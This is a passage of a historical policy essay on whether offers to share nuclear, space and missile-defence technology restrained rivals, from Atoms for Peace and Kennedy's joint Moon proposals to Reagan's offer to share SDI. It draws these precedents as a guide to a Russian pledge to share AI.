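Some evidence suggests that the bargain has worked. Almost every country joined, and civilian trade gave suppliers something to withhold. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that in the 1970s the United States at least partly succeeded each time it tried to block or tighten safeguards on proposed exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel) to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 1978 the United States began to require customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the main supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992.

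American officials also present technical help as a reason to support the treaty. According to one speech, *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, on the website New Paradigms Forum, the United States has given more than $374 million since 2010 for peaceful nuclear work through the IAEA, beyond its regular dues. This figure is evidence of American effort, but it doesn't show what the money achieved.

A good deal of evidence also counts against the bargain. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons while they were members of the treaty. Article IV does not clearly exclude enrichment or reprocessing, so a government can acquire most of what it needs for a bomb and describe it as civilian. Critics whom Miller quotes call this a "giant loophole", and Iran used the treaty to justify its enrichment programme. Suppliers have not always enforced the condition either. In 2008 they exempted India from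 their export rules, although it had never joined the treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998.

Suppliers often shared nuclear technology for reasons other than limiting the spread of weapons. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states used them to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also used them to strengthen other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided suppliers' choice of customers.

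It is also hard to know how many countries gave up nuclear weapons because of Article IV. Many never wanted them, some relied on an American or Soviet security guarantee, and others could not have afforded them. A country that joined the treaty for those reasons and then received a research reactor would look like evidence that the bargain had worked.

### The statistical dispute

The Chinese and Indian cases may be exceptions, so political scientists have compared countries that received nuclear help with countries that did not. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that civilian cooperation makes a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". Civilian help leaves a country with trained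 people and equipment, which make a bomb cheaper to build, and a later crisis can tempt the government to build one.

Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* examines a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, which he defines as transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that such assistance makes recipients more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, because they can skip stages of design and learn from people who have already solved the practical problems. Soviet aid to China falls into this category. Kroenig was also one of the four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010), published in *International Security*.

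Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries receiving the programme's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The IAEA's help may therefore make it slightly easier to divert nuclear material to weapons, which its inspections are meant to detect.

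All these studies have the same problem. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, as Mao did in 1954. The data would then show help followed by a weapons programme even if the help did not influence the decision.

Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation can set a weapons programme back. He thought its political effects in developing countries may "subtly but seriously hamper" their technical capacity, and that the usual view too readily assumes more technical help means more capacity. His main case was Yugoslavia under Tito, which explored building a bomb but never produced one.

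Miller tested the more specific claim that countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek or obtain the bomb. His data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000.

| Comparison | Without nuclear power | With nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working power reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting power reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
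| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

In the middle row, the yearly chance of a programme start is 0.51% with nuclear power and 0.20% without, which adds up to about 10% and 4% over twenty years. These percentages come from very few events, roughly 4 starts in 780 country-years with nuclear power and 11 in 5,418 without. A gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if reactors made no difference.

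Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. Miller used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant. After accounting for income and industry, he found that a power programme raised the odds of seeking weapons in a given year by about 40%, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine models, the estimated effect of nuclear power was negative.

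He acknowledged that a real effect is hard to detect when events are this rare. Some of his results also depend on how he classified North Korea. If it counts as having had a nuclear power programme, the success rate of weapons programmes in states with nuclear power rises to 50%, compared with about 29% in states without it. Other researchers' lists of weapons programmes show no consistent advantage either way.

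Miller and Fuhrmann can both be largely right, because they measured different things. Miller counted only power reactors, while Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements of all kinds. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller's measure also leaves out the Canadian reactor that made India's plutonium, because it was a research reactor. It is reasonable to conclude that training, research reactors and above all sensitive technology can help a government build a bomb, while a large power station running on imported fuel under inspection helps much less.

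### Russia's nuclear exports

Putin's comparison in Yaroslavl was with exports of this last type. Rosatom, the state corporation that runs Russia's civilian nuclear industry and also makes its warheads, handles these exports. Foreign customers deal only with the civilian side, which sells them reactors, fuel and training as a package, often with a loan from the Russian government. Russia agreed to lend about $11.4 billion for the Rooppur plant in Bangladesh and up to $25 billion for the El Dabaa plant in Egypt, most of the cost in each case.

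In Bangladesh and Egypt the customer owns the plant. Turkey's 2010 agreement for the Akkuyu plant, on its Mediterranean coast, is different. A company in which the Russian side must keep at least 51% builds, owns and operates the four reactors and sells electricity to Turkey at an agreed price. Turkish engineers have trained in Russia to work there, but the supplier still runs the plant, so Turkey is buying something closer to access than to a finished system.

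Rosatom rarely shares the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Russia set up an enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007. Other governments can buy a stake, which assures them a supply of fuel, but their engineers do not get to see how the centrifuges work. Used fuel also matters because it contains plutonium. Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station under a 2005 agreement that Iran would return it after use, and it has a similar arrangement with Bangladesh. In Egypt, Rosatom plans to build a store for used fuel at the plant.

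A customer may still get sensitive technology elsewhere if its supplier withholds it. Iran acquired its centrifuge technology through a Pakistani smuggling network while Russian engineers were working at Bushehr. Russia has also supplied sensitive technology itself. In the 1990s it built centrifuge plants in China, and in 2022 it delivered highly enriched uranium fuel for a new Chinese reactor that American officials fear will make plutonium for warheads. These deals did not create a new nuclear state, because China already had the bomb. But the most sensitive technology went to a strategic partner, much as Fuhrmann's findings on suppliers would predict.

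Most customers learn to operate and regulate a reactor but not to design one or make its fuel, so they depend heavily on their supplier. Miller notes that the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' nuclear programmes. The dependence can last for decades, because a reactor may run for sixty years and needs fuel assemblies made to fit it. Ukraine tried its first American-made assemblies in a Soviet-designed reactor in 2005 but stopped buying Russian fuel only after the invasion of 2022.

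A country with enough industry and persistence can escape this position. South Korea bought its first reactors abroad, bargained for years to learn how to build them, and now exports its own. Few of Rosatom's newer customers have the engineering firms to do the same.

Even the United States came to depend on Russia, which was recently providing about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American power stations. Congress banned the imports in 2024, with waivers for a few years, and Russia responded by restricting exports. Decades of trade had not made either government noticeably more restrained in military matters, and once relations broke down, each used the other's reliance on the trade against it.

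If Russia shared AI in the same way, its customers would therefore depend on Moscow for years after the first delivery.

### The effect on the superpower race

There is no good evidence that sharing slowed the American or Soviet build-up. In October 1953, a few weeks before his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower approved a strategy that relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, partly because they were cheaper than large armies. In the speech, he announced an accelerated programme of warning and defence systems. Most of the factories behind the huge growth in American warheads came from Korean War expansion plans, and neither the American nor the Soviet government is known to have cut such a plan because of Atoms for Peace.

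Both stockpiles might have grown even faster without the offer. The meetings in Geneva also had a modest benefit. They let scientists from the two blocs get to know each other, which may have helped when experts met there in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests.

The clearest link between nuclear sharing and superpower restraint is a case in which a state stopped sharing. Khrushchev ended nuclear help to China partly to protect the test-ban talks, because the United States and Britain would have had little trust in a partner that was giving away bomb designs. A state may therefore reassure its main rival by refusing to share with a third country, which is a difficulty for any pledge to share with the whole world.

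### The effect on the number of nuclear states

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. Sharing nuclear technology helped keep the number low, but it also helped several of the ten build their weapons. China used Soviet equipment and training to develop its bomb, and a Canadian reactor made the plutonium for India's. From the late 1950s, France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

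These transfers all came with weak inspection or none. Later exports of nuclear power technology usually came with safeguards, and the customers' record is much better. Miller lists 28 countries that had power reactors in operation or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued a bomb, among them Japan, Sweden and both Germanys. Only five countries began a power programme before a weapons programme. Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began, and scholars doubt that it ever wanted the bomb.

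Miller suggests two reasons why power programmes might restrain their owners. They attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a secret weapons project alongside them is easier to discover. They also depend on imported fuel and parts, so a government that is caught has more to lose. Iraq illustrates the first point. In 1983 the US Central Intelligence Agency could not identify a weapons programme there and thought that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead worked secretly on enriching uranium, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

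A determined government can also avoid the restraint by doing without a power programme, as Iraq did. Much of the caution among the 28 countries had other causes, such as American protection of Japan and West Germany. Conditional sharing probably helped to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, mostly by letting suppliers monitor their customers and threaten to cut off their fuel. It worked best on governments that had no pressing need for a bomb.

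## Did offers of joint spaceflight slow the space race?

Between 1961 and 1963, Kennedy tried three times to turn part of the space race with the Soviet Union into a joint project. He offered to share the work and the costs rather than to give away American know-how, though each side would have learned something about the other's methods.

### Kennedy's three approaches

On 25 May 1961 Kennedy announced that the United States would land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Less than two weeks later, at a summit in Vienna, he suggested to Khrushchev that their countries go together. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate*, Khrushchev reportedly first said no, then said "Why not?", and finally said that disarmament had to come first.

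Khrushchev (1962) prompted the second approach. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, he congratulated the United States on John Glenn's flight, the first by an American into orbit, and wrote that science would gain if the two countries pooled their efforts. Kennedy replied on 7 March with a list of projects, in a letter available online from the National Security Archive. Each country would launch a weather satellite and another to map the Earth's magnetic field. They would also test communications satellites together, exchange findings in space medicine and perhaps explore the Moon with unmanned probes. The item closest to sharing know-how was a swap of tracking stations. The United States would equip a station in the Soviet Union and train Soviet technicians to run it, and the Soviet Union would do the same in the United States.

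Khrushchev accepted most of the scientific projects two weeks later but did not take up the swap. In June, NASA's Hugh Dryden and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed on three of them: weather satellites, magnetic mapping and communications tests with the American Echo satellite. The *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian traces these talks. Even this small programme went slowly. *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs* (Webb, 1964), a report by the head of NASA to President Lyndon Johnson, recorded that the Soviet Union was late on most of its commitments.

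The third approach was public. On 20 September 1963, a few weeks after the test ban treaty, Kennedy proposed "a joint expedition to the moon" to the United Nations General Assembly and asked why the United States and the Soviet Union should duplicate each other's research and spending. He did not say which country would build what. According to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, Arthur Schlesinger, who was drafting the speech, wanted a dramatic offer to Moscow and put this one in on speculation, having forgotten that Kennedy had already made it in Vienna.

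### What the Soviet Union feared

Khrushchev gave one reason for caution in his letter to Kennedy of 20 March 1962: "the principles for designing and producing military rockets and space rockets are the same". Building spacecraft together, he wrote, would have to wait for an agreement on disarmament. He was right about the rockets. Yuri Gagarin reached orbit in April 1961 on a version of the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, and Glenn flew on an American one, the Atlas.

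His son Sergei, an engineer in the Soviet missile programme, later gave a more specific reason. In The World's *Khrushchev's son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019), he said that his father refused in Vienna because American engineers working alongside Soviet ones would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, which might provoke a first strike. Sergei was recalling a private conversation from decades earlier, but his account is consistent with the state of the Soviet missile force, which was much smaller than Khrushchev's boasts suggested. A visiting engineer could have seen that the R-7 took many hours to prepare for launch and that there were very few pads to launch it from.

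Joint work would also have revealed more about the Soviet programme than about the American one. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND research institute, pointed out soon after the UN speech that the Soviet Union could learn much of what NASA had to offer from American trade magazines. The United States knew very little about the Soviet programme. Webb saw this as an advantage, and his report proposed starting with an exchange of past results because the United States would give away little new information while the Soviet Union would have to disclose a good deal. Baruch had also asked the Soviet Union to open up first, and in both cases secrecy was one of the few assets it had.

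That secret mattered less by 1963, because the Pentagon had said publicly in autumn 1961 that the US nuclear force was far stronger than the Soviet one. This may be part of the reason Khrushchev warmed to the idea in 1963, if he did.

### Did Khrushchev reconsider?

The first Soviet reactions to the UN speech were friendly. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, quoted the foreign minister, Gromyko, calling it "very good". But the speech also accepted a Soviet proposal for talks on banning nuclear weapons from spacecraft, so his praise is weak evidence of his view on a joint Moon landing. Earlier that month Blagonravov had written to Dryden that talks on a manned landing should begin once both countries had landed instruments on the Moon. Neither country made a soft landing there until 1966.

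On 26 October Khrushchev said the Soviet Union was not planning to send cosmonauts to the Moon "at the present time". He wished the Americans success and said he would learn from their experience. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev*, a digest of the day's news, read the statement as ruling out a joint trip too, but in the words it quotes he refuses only to race.

Sergei Khrushchev claimed that his father then changed his mind and decided in early November 1963 to accept the offer (Sietzen, 1997, *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer*). By then, Sergei said, his father saw a way to save money without losing prestige. Kennedy was killed on 22 November, and Nikita Khrushchev did not have the same relationship with Johnson.

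The claim of a Soviet change of heart is plausible but weak. It comes from one witness, Sergei Khrushchev, 34 years later, and nobody has produced a Soviet document to support it. The space historian Asif Siddiqi told The Space Review that most of what is known about the Soviet response comes from Sergei, and that partly declassified files in Moscow may hold more. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the missiles, were firmly opposed. The evidence for the refusal is stronger because it comes from documents written at the time. Johnson repeated the offer at the United Nations on 2 December, and NASA (1964) told him on 30 April that there had been no Soviet response.

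### Could Kennedy have delivered?

Kennedy had not consulted Congress before the speech. Three days after it, Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on manned space flight, wrote to ask whether Kennedy had abandoned the national goal. The White House answered that a strong American programme allowed the country to offer cooperation without seeming weak. Teague told his staff he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas".

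In December 1963 Congress passed a NASA budget that barred the agency from spending the money on a joint manned lunar landing with any other country without Congress's consent. An earlier House version had singled out Communist countries. The ban came too late to explain Khrushchev's silence in the autumn, but it shows that Kennedy had promised something he could not deliver alone. When Johnson told Congress in January 1964 that the United States would go to the Moon with other powers if possible, he needed its permission to fund a joint landing.

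NASA would also have kept the joint project small. Webb's report rejected the popular idea of putting an American spacecraft on a Soviet rocket, because each side would have needed detailed knowledge of the other's design and the Soviet Union could have held up the American programme while secretly continuing its own. His guidelines ruled out any project that made the United States depend on Soviet performance. The most realistic proposals left were unmanned flights to survey landing sites and measure radiation and tiny meteoroids. Webb saw that even the value of sharing these results would depend on how close the race was. A side that was well ahead would have little interest in the other's data, and if the two were level, either might want to keep a good landing site to itself.

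So the United States would have kept building its own Moon rocket whatever Khrushchev replied. That made the offer safe for NASA, but it gave the Soviet Union little reason to stop.

### Did either side slow down?

The Soviet Union had been holding back from a manned landing since well before the UN speech. According to his son, Khrushchev thought the project too expensive, and Siddiqi says the Soviets doubted for several years that the Americans were serious. The Soviet Union did not approve a landing until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy had set his goal.

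The Soviet decision to pursue a Moon landing followed American progress. In January 1964 a test of the Saturn I rocket gave the United States more lifting power than the Soviet Union for the first time, and in May another test carried a dummy Apollo capsule. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, then made the landing his priority and persuaded Khrushchev to back it at a cost of about $4 billion. One of Korolev's engineers thought the May launch had prompted him, though Siddiqi regards his reasons as unclear.

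The American programme came closer to slowing because of the offer. Legislators who had supported Apollo as a race now wondered whether it still was one, and a House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion, from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. Congress eventually approved about $5.2 billion, well above the previous year's budget. Apollo was already under pressure over its cost, so the offer cannot explain the whole cut. After Kennedy's assassination, the programme became a memorial to him and was safe for several years.

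### Apollo–Soyuz

The superpowers flew together in July 1975, when an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit. The United States had won the race to the Moon six years earlier, which made sharing easier. Nixon told a visiting Soviet scientist that "it doesn't matter who is first because we will share the results", according to the National Security Archive's *US Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space Part 1* (2021).

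Engineers from the two countries agreed on a docking mechanism, and each side built its own half. The Americans added a small airlock because an Apollo crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at low pressure and a Soyuz crew breathed ordinary air. The two sides had to exchange measurements, procedures, radio frequencies and some training, but not the designs of their rockets or guidance systems. It is hard to see what the Soviet Union could have built with what it received, since knowing how to join two spacecraft does not teach a country how to make one. Critics in the United States nevertheless called the project a technological giveaway.

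Both sides limited what they shared. NASA proposed a further mission to a Soviet Salyut space station, but the Soviet side said this would not be possible. Some Salyut stations were military. Soviet specialists wanted to buy the suits that Apollo astronauts wore on the Moon. Three cosmonauts had died in 1971 when their cabin lost air and they had no pressure suits. The Central Intelligence Agency noted that such suits could have saved them, but that a Soviet Moon landing would also require suits of this type.

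US–Soviet relations had already improved when the two countries agreed to the Apollo–Soyuz flight. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972, at the same summit that produced the first limits on nuclear missiles. The flight did not restrain the military competition. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying its first missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the United States already had.

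Accounts differ on whether the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 harmed space cooperation. The National Security Archive describes cooperation as seemingly untouched, while *Soviet Space Cooperation*, written two years after the invasion, says it suffered. The second account is more accurate for the two governments' formal programme, since the United States let the 1972 agreement lapse in 1982, although some scientific exchanges survived.

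### From launchers to missiles

Khrushchev had worried about what joint work would reveal, but a state that supplies technology also has to worry about what the recipient will build with it. India's rocket programme is a well-documented case. NASA trained Indian engineers in the early 1960s, supplied the first rocket launched from India's range at Thumba in November 1963, and later provided unclassified reports on the Scout, a small American satellite launcher. West Germany helped with guidance and testing. In 1980 India put a satellite into orbit with the SLV-3, a four-stage rocket much like the Scout.

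A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who led the SLV-3 satellite launcher project, had trained at NASA and moved to India's missile programme in 1982. The Agni, a ballistic missile that India first tested in 1989, used the SLV-3's first stage. A missile also needs a warhead that survives re-entry, which a satellite launcher does not provide, and Indian engineers did much of the work on both rockets themselves. Foreign help therefore probably saved them time rather than making the missile possible. As with the Canadian reactor, though, nobody could take the training back once India had used it for missiles.

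### The space station

Russia's offer to sell India rocket technology became part of the bargaining over the International Space Station. In 1991 a Soviet state company had contracted to supply India with liquid-hydrogen engines and the means to make them. The United States objected that this broke the rules of an international arrangement to limit missile exports, and imposed sanctions. In July 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines but not the know-how to make them. That September Russia and the United States announced that they would jointly build a station, and the United States pledged $400 million over four years to Russia's nearly bankrupt space programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*.

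This case is the best evidence from the history of spaceflight that an offer to cooperate can lead a state to show restraint. The cooperation began quickly, Russia needed the money, and the United States could check whether the engine technology had gone to India. But Russia gave up an export rather than a weapon of its own, and the Cold War was already over. India later developed such an engine itself and flew it successfully in 2014.

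The United States later found the same leverage harder to use. In 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was acting to stop missile and weapons technology from reaching Iran. NASA then needed seats on Soyuz, and Congress relaxed the restriction in 2005. From the last shuttle flight in 2011 until 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz.

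In the 1990s, American shuttles made a series of flights to the Russian station Mir, which gave NASA experience of long stays in space. The two countries now operate the International Space Station together. Russian engines raise its orbit and American solar panels supply much of its power, so neither side can easily run it alone. Each government still designs and builds its own modules and rockets.

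The station, like Apollo–Soyuz, followed an improvement in relations. After the Soviet collapse, leaders on both sides used their space programmes as tools of reconciliation, according to The Moscow Times (2015). It is hard to establish whether the station then improved relations further. Isolating the effects of Russia's participation is difficult, though not impossible, according to George Washington University's *US-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight* (2015), which grew out of a workshop held in 2000. Mutual dependence seems to have helped the partnership outlast Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it prevented neither.

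### The limits on work with China

The United States has not made China a similar offer. In the 1990s two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, advised China on why its rockets were failing, and a congressional committee concluded that the advice could also help China's missiles. Since 2011 a clause in NASA's annual funding law, known as the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it.

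Later versions of the clause allow exceptions. NASA must consult the Federal Bureau of Investigation and certify to Congress in advance that an activity carries no risk of passing on technology or data with security or economic value. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses. In 2023 NASA used this procedure to let scientists it funds apply to study Moon samples that a Chinese probe had brought back. The clause does not cover multilateral meetings.

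The restriction may have kept some technology from China, but China still finished assembling its own space station, Tiangong, in 2022. A president who wanted to make China an offer like Kennedy's Moon offer would need help from Congress before NASA could spend anything on it.

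## Why did Gorbachev reject Reagan's offer to share missile defence?

President Ronald Reagan promised the Soviet Union a technology the United States did not yet have, which makes his offer the closest precedent to Putin's pledge. From 1983, he said repeatedly that if American scientists found a way to stop nuclear missiles, the United States would share it. He made the promise to Gorbachev at two summits and offered to put it in a treaty. Gorbachev told Reagan he could not take the offer seriously.

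### How a shield could help an attacker

Reagan called for research on missile defence in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. This research became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Its scientists hoped to shoot down missiles in flight, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. They were looking for ways to stop a militarily significant share of Soviet missiles, probably more than half, according to a paper released by the Reagan Library (2025).

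Each superpower deterred the other by being able to retaliate. An imperfect shield would not save a country from a full-scale attack, but it might save one that had struck first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 9,000 warheads on its missiles and an American shield stops 90% of incoming warheads. If the Soviet Union fires everything, 900 warheads get through. If the United States attacks first and destroys 90% of the Soviet warheads on the ground, only 900 are left to fire back, and 90 get through. Ninety would still be a catastrophe, but a president who expected war anyway might prefer that to 900. A Soviet leader who feared this would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

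The two countries had limited missile defences partly for this reason. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each could keep a small defence on land but could not develop, test or deploy one in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a looser reading of the treaty that would let it test lasers and other new kinds of defence in space, but it kept SDI within the stricter reading for the time being. In February 1987, in a paper attached to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, American officials acknowledged that SDI's ultimate purpose was incompatible with the treaty's.

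### From the first offer to the July letter

Six days after his speech, Reagan told reporters that a future president could give the Soviet Union the same defence, to prove that nobody needed to keep nuclear missiles. The idea was soon controversial at home. In a 1984 election debate, his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to handing the Soviet Union America's most advanced technology.

Reagan made the offer to Gorbachev at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. In the American account, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), Reagan said that whichever country developed a workable defence would share it, and that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to check that nobody there was building offensive weapons. Gorbachev would open laboratories only if the two countries first banned space weapons. He doubted that Reagan was sincere about sharing,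 since the United States did not share its best technology even with its allies.

Gorbachev also asked, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that no one could ask the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. This was a fair answer, but the same objection applied to his promise to share missile defence, since he was asking the Soviet people to rely on his word.

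Reagan was more specific in private when he gave guidance to his senior advisers on 12 June 1986, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986). Both countries would continue their research, and each would invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles. Once tests showed that a defence worked, its owner would share it with the other side, and eventually with "all responsible nations of the world". James Baker, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether the United States would share before the missiles were gone. Reagan left the timing to the negotiators.

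Reagan sent Gorbachev a version of this proposal on 25 July and pledged not to deploy a defence for about seven years. In a reply published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev called the American position "a bypass route to securing military superiority". He said that the Soviet Union had every means to make space weapons futile.

### Reykjavik

The two leaders met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon, according to the American note-taker's account in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" when the two countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its atomic monopoly after the Second World War.

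Gorbachev replied that the United States would not supply the Soviet Union with oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said that sharing the products of high technology would be a second American Revolution, and that it would not happen. Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained. *Reagan's Parting Shot*, a Los Angeles Times account from the same week, quotes a similar remark by Gorbachev about oil and gas technology.

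Gorbachev judged Reagan's promise by what the United States was doing at the time. It restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet Union because they might strengthen the Soviet armed forces. A government that withheld even dairy equipment seemed unlikely to share a missile shield, whose sensors and computers would be far more useful to those forces.

On the second day the two sides came close to an agreement without settling anything about sharing. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records the proposals the leaders read to each other in the final session. In the last versions, both sides would have promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and halved their strategic weapons in the first five. Reagan's text would have eliminated all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996 and let each country deploy defences afterwards. Gorbachev's would have eliminated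 strategic bombers as well, and confined all testing of space-based defences to the laboratory for the ten years. At one point Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

The talks broke down over the word "laboratory". Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that researchers would eventually have to test their work outdoors. He asked Gorbachev to give way as a favour. Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but that this was a matter of principle. He said people at home would call him a *durak*, a fool, if he allowed tests in space while his country gave up its missiles.

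Reagan mentioned sharing only briefly in that session, saying that the United States would make its defence available to the Soviet side "if it wants it". Neither of the texts he read out contained a clause on sharing. The day before, he had offered a treaty that would commit the United States to share, but he was now negotiating for one that would have let it deploy a shield in 1996 without sharing it.

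### What American officials meant by sharing

Gorbachev could not have known exactly what Reagan was offering, because the American government had not decided. Its members had at least four different offers in mind.

| What the United States would share | Who proposed it | What the Soviet Union would get |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings and visits to laboratories | Reagan, at Geneva in 1985 | Knowledge, but no defence |
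| Control of weapons in space | George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, in 1985 | A say in how the system worked |
| The system itself | Reagan, in June 1986 | A working defence, after joint tests |
| The benefits only | George Shultz, the Secretary of State, in 1987 | A world without ballistic missiles |

Shultz drew the distinction most sharply at the February 1987 meeting. According to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, he reminded his colleagues that they were offering to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He thought the clearest way to share those benefits with the whole world was to eliminate ballistic missiles. That would have made the Soviet Union somewhat safer without teaching it how to build a shield. Reagan had gone much further the previous June, when he told Shultz that the two sides could "share the knowledge" once they reached a decision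 on deployment, as an editorial note from the same office records.

Officials began planning how to share missile defence long after the first offer. In October 1985 a CIA official sent the agency's director a paper on the idea. In his covering note, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, he explained that he and his co-author had left out the technology of joint control because theirs was "a political proposal". The following June, more than three years after Reagan's speech, John Poindexter, the national security adviser, told senior officials that they still had to "figure out a way to share". The notes for his remarks, the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, also suggest using Soviet fears of a costly technical competition, which sharing was supposed to relieve, as leverage in the negotiations.

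By July 1986 an interagency group had studied and rejected Keyworth's plan for joint control of space-based defences. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Poindexter told Reagan that the Soviet Union might secretly prevent a jointly run system from working, or learn enough about it to develop countermeasures. Under criteria the group drew up, any other plan for sharing had to show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority, comply with American policy on technology transfer, and give the Soviet Union no way around the defence. It is hard to see how any plan could have met all of these criteria, since the technology transfer policy was the reason Gorbachev distrusted the offer.

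Officials then began a secret study, called Thresher Rain, to support the offer in Reagan's July letter. By February 1987 they were evaluating the costs, benefits and risks of each option. That month Reagan suggested an international defence against any ballistic missile, with a group of countries monitoring it. Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, described how this might work in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*. He imagined an international body that would control sensors and interceptors in space and launch test missiles to check that the system fired at missiles from any country. Defences on the ground would stay under national control.

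Carlucci also identified the main problem with sharing a shield, which was that the access needed to make the offer believable would weaken the shield. The Soviet Union would need some assurance that the Americans had not rigged the system, and would probably have to see its computer programs and command arrangements. Soviet engineers could use the same information to work out how to defeat it. They could also learn from the tests, and might discover how well American satellites detected missile launches. If the United States had given up its missiles, it would be relying on this weakened shield.

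Few of Reagan's advisers shared his enthusiasm. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, said that sharing "has always scared the pants off some". Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser, expected the Soviet Union to fill the international group with countries it could influence. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the idea would require a new kind of negotiation. Weinberger did see some value in sharing, because it would put the United States in "a high moral position". He asked whether the United States would have to wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead. "Hell no!" Reagan replied, adding that he would love to see Congress try to cut SDI's budget once he had presented the programme this way.

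The condition for sharing, the elimination of ballistic missiles, was just as vague. About a month before Reykjavik, Weinberger wanted Reagan's meaning explained further, and Poindexter proposed that their staffs work it out. According to Carlucci, it was only after the summit that Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to eliminate the missiles by 1996 within the existing defence budget.

### What Gorbachev wanted instead

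Gorbachev instead proposed keeping SDI in the laboratory and strengthening the ABM Treaty while both countries reduced their missiles. Those cuts would make an American shield more dangerous to the Soviet Union. In the example above, halving the Soviet force to 4,500 warheads would halve the number that got through in a full-scale attack, from 900 to 450.

Gorbachev said in Reykjavik that if the United States built a shield anyway, the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical". He did not say what it would be, but the Soviet Union could have built more warheads, added decoys or attacked the satellites that guided the interceptors. These methods might well have cost less than the shield. Nitze had said in 1985 that a defence was worth having only if it was cheaper to expand than the missiles needed to overwhelm it, and nobody had shown that SDI could meet that standard.

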